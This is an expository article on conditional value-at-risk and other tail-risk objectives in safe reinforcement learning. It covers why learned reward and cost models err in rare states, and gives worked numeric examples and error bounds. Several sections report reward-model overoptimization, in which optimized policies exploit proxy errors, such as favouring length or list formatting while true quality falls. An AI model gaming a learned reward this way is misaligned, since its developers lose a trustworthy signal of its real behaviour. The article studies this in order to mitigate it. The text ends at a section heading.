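# Errors of learned reward and cost models in the rare states that tail-risk objectives emphasize

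## Tail risk measures and learned cost estimates

A tail-risk objective evaluates a decision-making system by its worst outcomes instead of its average one. The idea comes from finance, where risk managers want to know how much a portfolio loses in a bad month. Researchers in reinforcement learning have adopted it for robots, vehicles and other systems whose rare failures matter more than their ordinary performance. In practice, a learned model, usually a neural network, estimates how bad the worst outcomes are, but its training data contains few of them. Researchers in statistics, safe reinforcement learning and, more recently, language model training study whether a tail-risk objective still gives protection when the estimate is based on so few examples.

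### Policies, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, which is zero when nothing undesirable happens and positive when, say, the robot drives into a hazard. Costs add up over an episode as rewards do.

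A designer could subtract cost from reward, but would then have to decide in advance how many metres of progress are worth one collision. The usual alternative is to treat the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which means setting a cost limit d and looking for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost per episode is at most d.

A policy can keep its expected cost within the limit while some episodes far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies a limit of d = 25, though one episode in ten costs four times that limit. The policy fails if the same limit is applied to the average cost of the ten worst episodes, which is 100.

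Trained policies can have much higher costs in their worst episodes than on average. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits expected cost, on PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. Over three training runs, the mean cost was 19, while the average over the worst tenth of episodes was 139. The policies also barely did the task. Their return was 2.9, against about 25 for the best algorithms in the comparison.

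### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Tail risk measures depend on the tail mass α, the fraction of outcomes counted as the tail. At α = 0.1, the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the tail begins, which an episode exceeds with probability α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average cost in the tail. Much of the literature instead states the confidence level 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" is the CVaR at α = 0.05.

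For the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. VaR at α = 0.1 is 0, because the probability of a cost above 0 is exactly 0.1. It would still be 0 if each bad episode cost 100,000, which is a good reason to prefer CVaR when the size of a disaster matters. A larger α includes harmless episodes in the tail, so CVaR falls to 50 at α = 0.2 and to 25 at α = 0.4, where the policy just meets the limit. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, 10. When costs cannot be negative, CVaR cannot exceed the mean divided by α, and this policy reaches that bound at each of these values of α. A limit of 25 on the mean therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average 250.

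Another defect of VaR is that a portfolio's VaR can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Kisiala, 2015) illustrates this with two investments that each lose 1,000 with probability 0.04 and never lose together. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0, but a portfolio holding both has a VaR of 1,000. The CVaR is 800 for each investment and 1,000 for the portfolio, which is less than their sum of 1,600. CVaR never exceeds the sum for the parts and meets the other requirements for a "coherent" risk measure, while VaR in general does not.

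The standard way to compute CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. With C for the cost of an episode and E for the expected value, it reads:

CVaR(C) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) · E( max(C − t, 0) ) }

Here t is a trial threshold. The formula averages the amount by which outcomes exceed t, counting outcomes below t as zero, then divides by α and adds t. If t is where the tail begins, the result is the average cost in the tail. Raising t by one unit adds one to the total and subtracts the share of outcomes above t, divided by α. These effects cancel when that share is exactly α, so minimizing over t locates the start of the tail, which is VaR. The calculation therefore doesn't require knowing VaR or the shape of the distribution in advance, and an ordinary average over a sample of episodes can estimate the expected value. The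 expression is also convex in t, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

The 90/10 policy is an easy way to check the formula. At t = 0 the formula gives 0 + 10 × (0.1 × 100) = 100, and at t = 50 it gives 50 + 10 × (0.1 × 50) = 100. The total is 100 for every t from 0 to 100 and higher outside that range. VaR is the left end of the range, 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed for simplicity that losses vary continuously. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, they extended the theory to cases where a single loss value can have positive probability. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above VaR, but for the 90/10 policy that would be the average of everything, 10. The correct procedure averages over exactly the worst share α, counting only part of a value's probability where necessary. In an example from Kisiala, losses of 1,000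 and 900 each have probability 0.01, and a loss of 800 has probability 0.18. The worst 5% then consists of both extreme losses and 3 percentage points of the 800s, which gives a CVaR of 860.

CVaR weights all outcomes in the tail equally and gives no weight to the rest. Spectral risk measures allow other weightings. They sort outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average, in which the weights are never negative, sum to one and never increase as outcomes improve. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a measure of this form to be coherent, and wrote that such a measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". The mean is a spectral measure with equal weights throughout, and CVaR is one with a weight of 1/α on the worst share α and zero on the rest. VaR is not a spectral measure, because it puts all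 its weight on a single point at the edge of the tail and none on the worse outcomes beyond it.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Most training algorithms cannot handle a hard limit directly, so they turn it into a penalty. They maximize return minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit d, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, they raise λ if the estimated cost is above d and lower it if the estimated cost is below d, in a small step proportional to the difference, but never let λ fall below zero. The algorithm thus learns how heavily to weigh collisions against progress, which the designer did not want to fix in advance.

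Whether λ rises or falls can depend on which cost measure the update uses. For the 90/10 policy with d = 25, the mean gives 10 − 25 = −15, so λ falls and the penalty for bad episodes shrinks. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives 100 − 25 = 75, so λ rises.

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) combined the multiplier with the formula for CVaR. Their algorithms adjust the policy and the threshold t to lower the combined objective, and adjust λ to raise it. They proved that the algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions, under several technical conditions. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Tetteh and Fleming note that with nonlinear function approximation, the multiplier does not guarantee that the policy will meet even a limit on the mean. *CSPO* (2026) describes how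 the standard update can overshoot and oscillate where the constraint is highly sensitive to changes in the policy, and proposes a steadier one.

### Cost models, critics and dynamics models

An "estimated cost" can come from any of three learned functions, which are easy to confuse. A cost model scores how harmful a single state, action or response is, and a reward model scores how good it is. A cost critic estimates the total future cost that follows from a state and action under a given policy. A dynamics model predicts the next state without assigning it a value.

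When a robot is rolling toward a staircase but is still a metre away, the cost model should output zero, since nothing has gone wrong yet. The critic should predict a high future cost if the policy will keep the robot rolling. The dynamics model should predict where the robot will be after the next motor command. Any of the three can be wrong while the other two are right, and they tend to go wrong in different ways. The critic's correct output changes whenever the policy changes, whereas the cost model's does not. The critic's training target is the observed cost plus its discounted prediction for the next state, so an error at the staircase spreads back to the corridor that leads there.

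Which of these functions must be learned depends on the field. In Safety-Gymnasium, a public suite of simulated robot tasks, a fixed rule computes the immediate cost. In the tests of *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the agent receives a cost of 1 at each step on which it violates a constraint, and 0 otherwise. Robot benchmarks commonly work this way, so methods need to learn only the critic, plus a dynamics model if they plan ahead. No one can write such a rule for whether a paragraph is harmful, so developers of language models train the cost model itself, typically on people's judgements of sample responses. Experiments on simulated robots therefore usually test errors in predicting a known cost, and provide little evidence about what happens when the definition of cost is itself an estimate.

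A critic that outputs only an expected cost cannot be used to compute CVaR. Tail-risk methods generally replace it with a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost, often as a list of quantiles. In one controller that Tetteh and Fleming built, each cost critic outputs 16 quantiles, and the policy's penalty is the average of the four largest, a CVaR at α = 0.25. This CVaR is a forecast of discounted future cost from one state and action. They judge the finished policy by a CVaR computed from the undiscounted costs of complete episodes, and they warn that the two are not interchangeable.

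*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses two estimates of CVaR. It adjusts the multiplier λ using the CVaR of recent real episodes, to keep λ independent of the critic's errors. But the policy learns from the critic's CVaR estimate, so those errors still affect its choice of actions.

A common partial remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks separately for the same task, each starting from different random weights. Their average is usually steadier than any single network's estimate, and their disagreement gives a rough idea of how uncertain the answer remains given the data. A cautious designer adds this disagreement to the estimated cost. While their robot collects data, Tetteh and Fleming instead subtract one standard deviation across three critics from the estimated tail cost, so that the robot tries actions whose cost is still uncertain.

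### The central argument

The case against trusting tail-risk objectives that run on learned estimates has two premises.

1. Learned estimates of reward and cost are least accurate in rare states, because the training data contain few examples of them.
2. Tail measures give those states the most weight.

A policy trained on a tail measure depends most on the cost estimates for rare, high-cost states. If those estimates are also the least reliable, the policy may learn to exploit their errors instead of avoiding disasters.

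If the estimated cost of one of the ten worst episodes out of 100 is off by 100, the mean shifts by 1 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 shifts by 10, provided the episode stays in the tail. Keswani and colleagues bound the error more generally. If a critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is off by at most δ/√α, which is about 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. The actual error can be much smaller.

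The argument also depends on rare states and costly outcomes coinciding, which is only partly true. A tail of α = 0.1 is not especially rare. Tetteh and Fleming trained most of their policies for a million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so each of those policies had at least a thousand episodes, with a hundred or more in the worst tenth. At α = 0.001, the tail might contain only one episode.

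A rough estimate of CVaR can protect better than an accurate estimate of the mean. If a policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest, its mean cost is 10, so a perfect estimate of the mean would allow the policy under a limit of 25. An estimate of its CVaR that is half the true value, 50 instead of 100, would still exceed the limit and rule the policy out.

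## Why learned reward and cost models err most in rare states

A learned model can be accurate on average and badly wrong in the states that a tail measure emphasizes. The usual way to fit a cost model is to minimize squared error, the average over the training data of the squared difference between predicted and true cost. Suppose 1 state in 1,000 is a catastrophe with a cost of 100, and all other states cost nothing. A model that predicts 50 for the catastrophe and is exact everywhere else has a loss of 50²/1,000 = 2.5. A model that is exact for the catastrophe and off by 2 everywhere else has a loss of 0.999 × 2², or about 4. Of these two models, minimizing squared error selects the first, which predicts only half the true cost of the catastrophe.

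That choice is sensible for estimating the mean cost, which is actually 0.1. The model that underrates the catastrophe gives 0.05, while the other gives about 2.1 if its errors are all upward. The ranking reverses for CVaR at α = 0.001, where the first model gives 50 and the second gives the correct value, 100.

A large enough network with enough data and training time could fit both common and rare states. The two conflict because they share the network's weights, so a correction for a rare state can disturb predictions for common ones, and because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Nearly all corrections also come from common states. If each training step uses 100 random states, about nine steps in ten contain no catastrophe.

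### Few examples and a pull toward the average

Label noise causes larger errors in rare states because there are fewer labels to average. If labels vary around the true cost with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 5,000 labels has a standard error of about 0.3, but the average of 5 has a standard error of about 9.

Training repeatedly on the same few examples does not seem to help much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of many sizes to predict which of two responses to a prompt is better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the data gave the same results as one, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. These results are for whole datasets, and a model can apply some of what it learns from common responses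 to rare ones, so we can't infer from them how many rare examples are enough.

Developers also use regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, to keep a network from memorizing noise. Where data are thin, regularization pulls predictions toward the average. In a simple version, the penalty has the same effect as adding five imaginary observations at the average cost, here close to zero. With 5,000 real examples of a cost of 100, the model predicts 99.9, but with five it predicts 50. Regularization usually improves accuracy, because apparent extremes in noisy data are often partly noise, but it also lowers the predicted cost of a real catastrophe that has few examples.

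*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward. In this model, the expected reward of a response that appears in no comparison stays at the overall average, whatever the labels on other responses. Real networks generalize between similar responses, which the independence assumption rules out, so the size of their error on unseen responses depends on how well they generalize.

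### What preference comparisons leave open

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons instead of numerical costs. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities of such choices. With r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, it reads:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))))

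Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged, and that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is a serious problem for CVaR over a mixture of prompts, which requires ranking answers to different prompts against each other. For example, the worst answer to a question about drug doses may be lethal, while the worst answer to a question about cake may only be bland. Comparisons within each prompt contain no evidence that the lethal answer is worse, so their ranking depends on how the network happens to generalize.

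Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. This makes separately trained models comparable, but it pushes the sum toward zero whether both answers are dangerous or both are harmless. Labels on single responses, such as toxicity ratings, determine the constant without such a penalty.

Even within a prompt, the data determine score differences only between responses that are connected by a chain of comparisons. If raters compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, raising the scores of both C and D by 10 doesn't change the fit.

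Even a direct comparison gives little information about the size of a large difference. If the true gap is 5, the formula predicts that a rater will choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons. If it is 10, that happens about once in 22,000. A hundred unanimous labels are not enough to tell a gap of 5 from one of 10, or a bad answer from a far worse one. Training also does little to widen a gap that is already clear, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when they differ by 5. Rating scales have a similar problem if their lowest grade covers both an insult and instructions for making a poison.

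Raters also disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of them favored the lower-scoring response. Rare responses appear in too few comparisons for independent mistakes to average out.

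### A policy that moves away from the data

These errors would exist even if the policy never changed, but changing it can add more. Raters judge responses from one policy, and optimization then produces another, whose typical responses may have been rare in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's output.

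Gao and colleagues measured how reward changes as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller "proxy" models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score continued to rise, a pattern called overoptimization.

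For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fits the gold score:

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. The researchers chose this form using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

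Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the proxy can learn to reward length and keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting responses with high proxy scores selects partly for noise, but the true reward still rises, half as fast as the proxy score.

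This is good evidence that reward models can fail on responses unlike their training data, but the gold score is an average, so it does not measure how bad the worst responses were. Optimization also favours responses that the proxy overrates, so the proxy's error is probably larger on the optimized policy's output than on an equally unusual response picked at random.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use the kind of separate reward model used in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading responses against written criteria. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On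 science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Reward models improve slowly with more data. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tuned the amount of optimization and recorded the highest gold score. The gain in that score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% when the data increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. In their mathematical model, growth is slow because finding a response further out in the tail of a normal distribution takes exponentially more comparisons. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the worst responses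 in that model take as many comparisons to find as the best, though the experiment looked only for the best.

### Reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds can prevent overoptimization. They scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for variance. They also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement.

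With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to overoptimization for n up to 12,500. For a proxy with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of a single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

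Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data in two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. On a summarization task, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model chose the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

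Ensembles still helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on the summarization task, such an ensemble beat the original policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 85.3% for an average single model. Ensembles failed where all their members had learned the same shortcut. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were in list form, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. In the summarization task, the ensemble led to summaries twice as long.

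Disagreement between models is a poor warning sign of error far from the data, because the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues may have seen better results partly because their labels came from another reward model, whose preferences may be easier to learn than people's.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network, and others that average several models' weights into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single trained model. Sharing a network saves memory but also gives the members more in common, which was the weakness Eisenstein and colleagues identified.

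### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Reward models also do worse on unfamiliar data in newer tests, but these tests rarely show why. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts instead of reusing those from existing evaluations. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark is also meant to be harder, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

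*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preference datasets they had not been trained on and found that they performed worse. The datasets differed in prompt length, response length and labelling criteria all at once, so the comparison could not isolate a cause. *Reward Auditor* (2025) instead altered the inputs in ten specific ways. On chat prompts, all ten alterations had statistically significant effects on two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

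Results like these support the claim that error grows with distance from the training data. They don't establish that error is largest for catastrophes, because they cover whole sets of unfamiliar examples, most of which may be harmless.

### Cost critics in new environments

Critics have a similar problem, since they must predict what follows from states that the policy may only recently have begun to visit. For language models that solve math problems, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a conventional critic with a generative one, which uses a language model's ability to produce text. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on familiar problems and less than half the conventional critic's on harder competition problems. How much unfamiliar data increases a critic's error therefore depends heavily on the kind of model.

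*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports diagnostics for cost critics from five simulated tasks. The agent adapts to each new task using its history of actions and results, without changing its weights. Four cost critics estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the system uses the highest estimate as a precaution. If that estimate exceeds the remaining cost budget, the system makes the action less likely.

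In three of the tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edges during testing. In the other two, legged robots had to run at new speeds within the training range. The researchers checked whether each cost estimate was at least as large as the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next action with the lowest estimated cost. An estimate that fails this check is too low relative to the critics' own estimate for the next step.

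| Task | Test conditions | Estimates passing, average of four critics | Estimates passing, highest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| SafeDarkMujoco-Point | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| SafeDarkMujoco-Car | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| SafeVelocity-HalfCheetah | New speeds within the training range | 72.8% | 70.5% |
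| SafeVelocity-Ant | New speeds within the training range | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Between 10% and 30% of the deployed estimates failed. Taking the highest of the four critics' estimates raised the pass rate in three tasks and lowered it in two. This can lower the pass rate because it raises the estimate for the next state as well as the current one.

Not all these failures can be blamed on unfamiliar states. Kwon and colleagues give no matching figures for the training conditions, and the lowest pass rate comes from a task within the training range. The check also tests only whether a critic's estimates are consistent with one another, so showing that they are too low requires comparing them with the costs that later occur.

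### Where rare states are not the least accurate

Some extreme states are rare but easy to recognize. If no safe state resembles a robot lying on its back, a network can learn a high cost for that position from a few examples without making its other predictions worse. Other rare states follow the same pattern as common ones. If cost rises steadily with speed, a model trained on many slow collisions may predict the cost of a fast one reasonably well.

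A more obvious change in the data does not always do more damage. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which derive a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a response. The implicit models were less robust than ordinary ones to changes in wording, but did as well or better when the subject area changed.

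The premise also fails where a fixed rule computes the immediate cost, as in Safety-Gymnasium. Such a rule is exact in rare and common states alike, although critics can still err in the rare ones.

Designers can also change how often rare states appear in training. In the squared-error example, the model that is exact for the catastrophe has the lower loss if catastrophes make up more than 1 in 626 training states, rather than the original 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10, its loss is 3.6, against 250 for the model that predicts 50. Giving existing examples more weight has the same effect on the loss, but it adds no information about catastrophes missing from the data. Someone still has to find or construct examples of those.

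## How tail weighting magnifies estimation error

CVaR averages the costs of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so each of those outcomes gets 1/α times the weight it has in the mean. An error in one of their estimated costs therefore affects CVaR 1/α times as much as it affects the mean, or 100 times as much when α = 0.01.

CVaR can also be defined as the highest average cost that reweighting the outcomes can produce, if no weight exceeds 1/α times its original value and the weights still sum to one. Reaching that maximum means putting as much weight as possible on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until none is left. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this form to train classifiers meant to work for every group of people in the data, including groups the developer has not identified. With a learned cost model, the weights depend on the estimated costs, so an outcome can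 get the maximum weight just because the model overestimates its cost.

### A bound on the error in CVaR

Sort the outcomes from mildest to worst, and let e(u) be the error in the estimated cost at rank u, which runs from 0 to 1. The error in the mean is the average of e(u) over all ranks, while the error in CVaR is its average over the worst share α. With δ for the root-mean-square of e(u) over all ranks, Keswani and colleagues derive their bound of δ/√α in three steps:

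1. The average error in the tail is at most the root-mean-square error in the tail, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
2. The squared errors average δ² over all ranks. Even if all of the error is in the tail, the tail covers a share α of the ranks, so the squared errors there average at most δ²/α.
3. The square root of this, δ/√α, is therefore the most by which CVaR can be off.

*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) proves a companion bound, in which the error in CVaR is at most the average absolute error divided by α.

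Both bounds can hold with equality. Suppose an estimate is 50 too low throughout the worst 1% of outcomes and correct everywhere else. The mean is off by 0.5, and CVaR at α = 0.01 is off by 50. Here δ is √(0.01 × 50²) = 5, so δ/√α is 5/0.1 = 50. The average absolute error is 0.5, and dividing it by α also gives 50.

An estimate that is 5 too low at every rank has the same δ, but its mean and its CVaR are each off by only 5. By the first step of the proof, the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error within the tail. The factor 1/√α appears only because δ averages the tail's errors with those of all other outcomes. If a critic is as accurate in the tail as elsewhere, its CVaR is off by at most δ. Tail weighting therefore magnifies error most when the first premise also holds and the errors are concentrated in rare, costly outcomes.

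Underestimating tail costs causes a smaller percentage error in the mean than in the CVaR when ordinary outcomes also have costs, but not when all the cost is in the tail. Suppose the worst 1% of outcomes cost 200 each and a model estimates 150. If the other 99% cost 20 each, the estimated mean is about 2% too low and the estimated CVaR for the worst 1% is 25% too low. If the other 99% cost nothing, both estimates are 25% too low.

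Because the bound compares sorted costs, it also doesn't measure whether the model puts the right outcomes in the tail. If a cost model swaps the scores of a fire and a harmless spill, δ is zero over the two and the CVaR is correct, but a policy trained on that model would learn to avoid spills.

### Noise that averages to zero

Errors that cancel in the mean can still raise CVaR. Suppose every outcome has a true cost of 10, and the model's scores are normally distributed around 10 with standard deviation 2. The mean score and the true CVaR are both 10, but the CVaR of the scores is about 13.5 at α = 0.1, 15.3 at α = 0.01 and 16.7 at α = 0.001. The outcomes with the highest 1% of scores are no worse than the others and happened to receive the largest upward errors.

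The reweighting description explains why this happens. With weights chosen from the true costs, the noise would average out and the weighted average of the scores would equal the true CVaR. The CVaR of the scores is the highest average that any allowed weighting can produce, so it must be at least that high. This holds whenever the noise averages zero at every level of true cost, even if the noise is not normal or depends on the true cost. *Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models* (2009) states that such noise makes a quantity more dispersed in convex order. According to *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026), a class of risk measures that includes CVaR never gives the more dispersed quantity a lower risk. Scoring more episodes reduces sampling error but does not remove this bias.

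Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out the size of the bias for banks. A bank simulates many market scenarios and, within each, estimates the value of its derivatives from a smaller number of simulated price paths. The estimated loss in each scenario then has an error that averages zero. For small errors, their derivation gives:

bias in CVaR ≈ σ² · f(VaR) / (2α)

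Here σ² is the variance of the error for losses near VaR, and f(VaR) is the probability density of the true losses at that point. Their last line omits the factor 1/α, but the preceding line includes it, and a direct calculation with normal losses confirms that the factor belongs there.

The density at VaR matters because noise biases CVaR only by moving outcomes across the edge of the tail. An outcome deep in the tail stays there whether its cost is slightly overestimated or underestimated, so these errors cancel. Near the edge, outcomes with overestimated costs enter the tail and those with underestimated costs drop out. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest, and the cost estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 2. At α = 0.1, the tail still consists of exactly the bad episodes, and CVaR stays at 100. At α = 0.05, the tail contains only the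 half of the bad episodes with the higher estimates, and CVaR rises to about 101.6.

The bias is also small when true costs vary much more than the noise. If true costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, noise with a standard deviation of 2 adds about 0.5 to CVaR at α = 0.01, compared with 5.3 when every outcome has the same true cost. *Estimation of Expected Shortfall under Various Experimental Conditions* (Jurečková, Kalina and Večeř, 2022) gives an upper bound on CVaR at α = 0.04 for standard normal losses measured with error. The bound rises 9%, from 2.154 without error to 2.347 when the error's variance can be up to a fifth of the variance of the losses.

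In Gordy and Juneja's setting, doubling the number of price paths per scenario halves the variance of the error and therefore the bias. Querying a trained network repeatedly does not reduce its error in this way, because the network normally returns the same score for the same input. Averaging an ensemble of networks reduces only the part of the error that they do not share.

Learned models can also underestimate tail risk. Suppose a model cannot distinguish one state that costs 100 from 99 that cost 0. Predicting 1 for all of them minimizes squared error and gets the mean right, but it makes CVaR at α = 0.01 equal to 1 instead of 100. The true costs scatter around the predictions, so the convex-order argument applies in reverse and the estimated CVaR cannot be higher than the true one. A distributional critic could avoid the problem by predicting a 1% chance of a cost of 100, if it had enough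 data to learn that chance.

### Wrong labels in the tail

Mistakes in the training data can have a similar effect. If one outcome in 10,000 has a recorded cost of 10,000 when its true cost is near zero, the mean rises by 1 and CVaR at α = 0.01 rises by about 100.

Zhai and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network to minimize either its average loss or the CVaR of its loss, which concentrates on the examples the network predicts worst. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR training gave lower and less stable accuracy than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served demographic group. After they removed 1,000 examples with unusually high loss, CVaR training became stable and performed well. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which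 barely affected the network trained on average loss but considerably reduced the accuracy and stability of the one trained on CVaR.

DORO, a proposed remedy, discards a small share of the highest-loss examples at each training step and applies CVaR to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability on the original data. For a cost model, however, the highest-loss examples may include genuine catastrophes as well as labelling mistakes, and discarding examples by loss alone does not separate the two.

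Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, analyse an estimator designed to withstand corrupted data. It splits the data into blocks, caps extreme losses within each block and takes the median across blocks. Their bound on its error still contains the factor 1/α, both for corruption and for ordinary sampling error. They describe the estimator as impractical for models with many parameters.

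### Limits on CVaR compared with limits on the mean

None of this makes the mean a better safeguard against disasters, because even an exact mean says little about the tail. Keswani and colleagues compare two policies whose costs are never negative. One has an estimated CVaR of at most d, and the other an estimated mean of at most d. If the critic's root-mean-square quantile error is δ in both cases, then:

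- with the limit on estimated CVaR, true CVaR is at most d + δ/√α;
- with the limit on the estimated mean, true CVaR is at most (d + δ)/α.

Under a CVaR limit, the upper bound on the true CVaR is the limit plus the largest possible error in the CVaR estimate. The bound under a mean limit follows because the true mean can exceed its estimate by at most δ, and CVaR can be as high as the true mean divided by α. With d = 25, δ = 10 and α = 0.1, the true CVaR is at most about 57 under the CVaR limit and at most 350 under the mean limit. The CVaR limit gives the smaller upper bound for every α below 1.

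Even an exact estimate of the mean would lower the second figure only to 250. The CVaR limit would give a guarantee that weak only if δ reached about 71, almost three times the cost limit. This is a strong argument for using a rough estimate of the tail, though the comparison is between worst cases, and a policy under a mean limit may have a CVaR well below 250. The robot policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained with a mean limit did not do much better than their worst case. Their CVaR at α = 0.1 was 139, and their mean cost allowed at most 190.

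A designer could get the same protection from a much lower limit on the mean. If estimates were exact, a mean limit of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1. But it would also rule out a policy with a cost of 5 in every episode, which has no bad tail.

Noisy scores can also make safe policies fail a CVaR limit. If a policy's true cost is 20 in every episode and the scores have noise of standard deviation 4, its estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 27, which is over the limit of 25. This error reduces return but does not cause a dangerous policy to be accepted.

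### Whether δ is small and known

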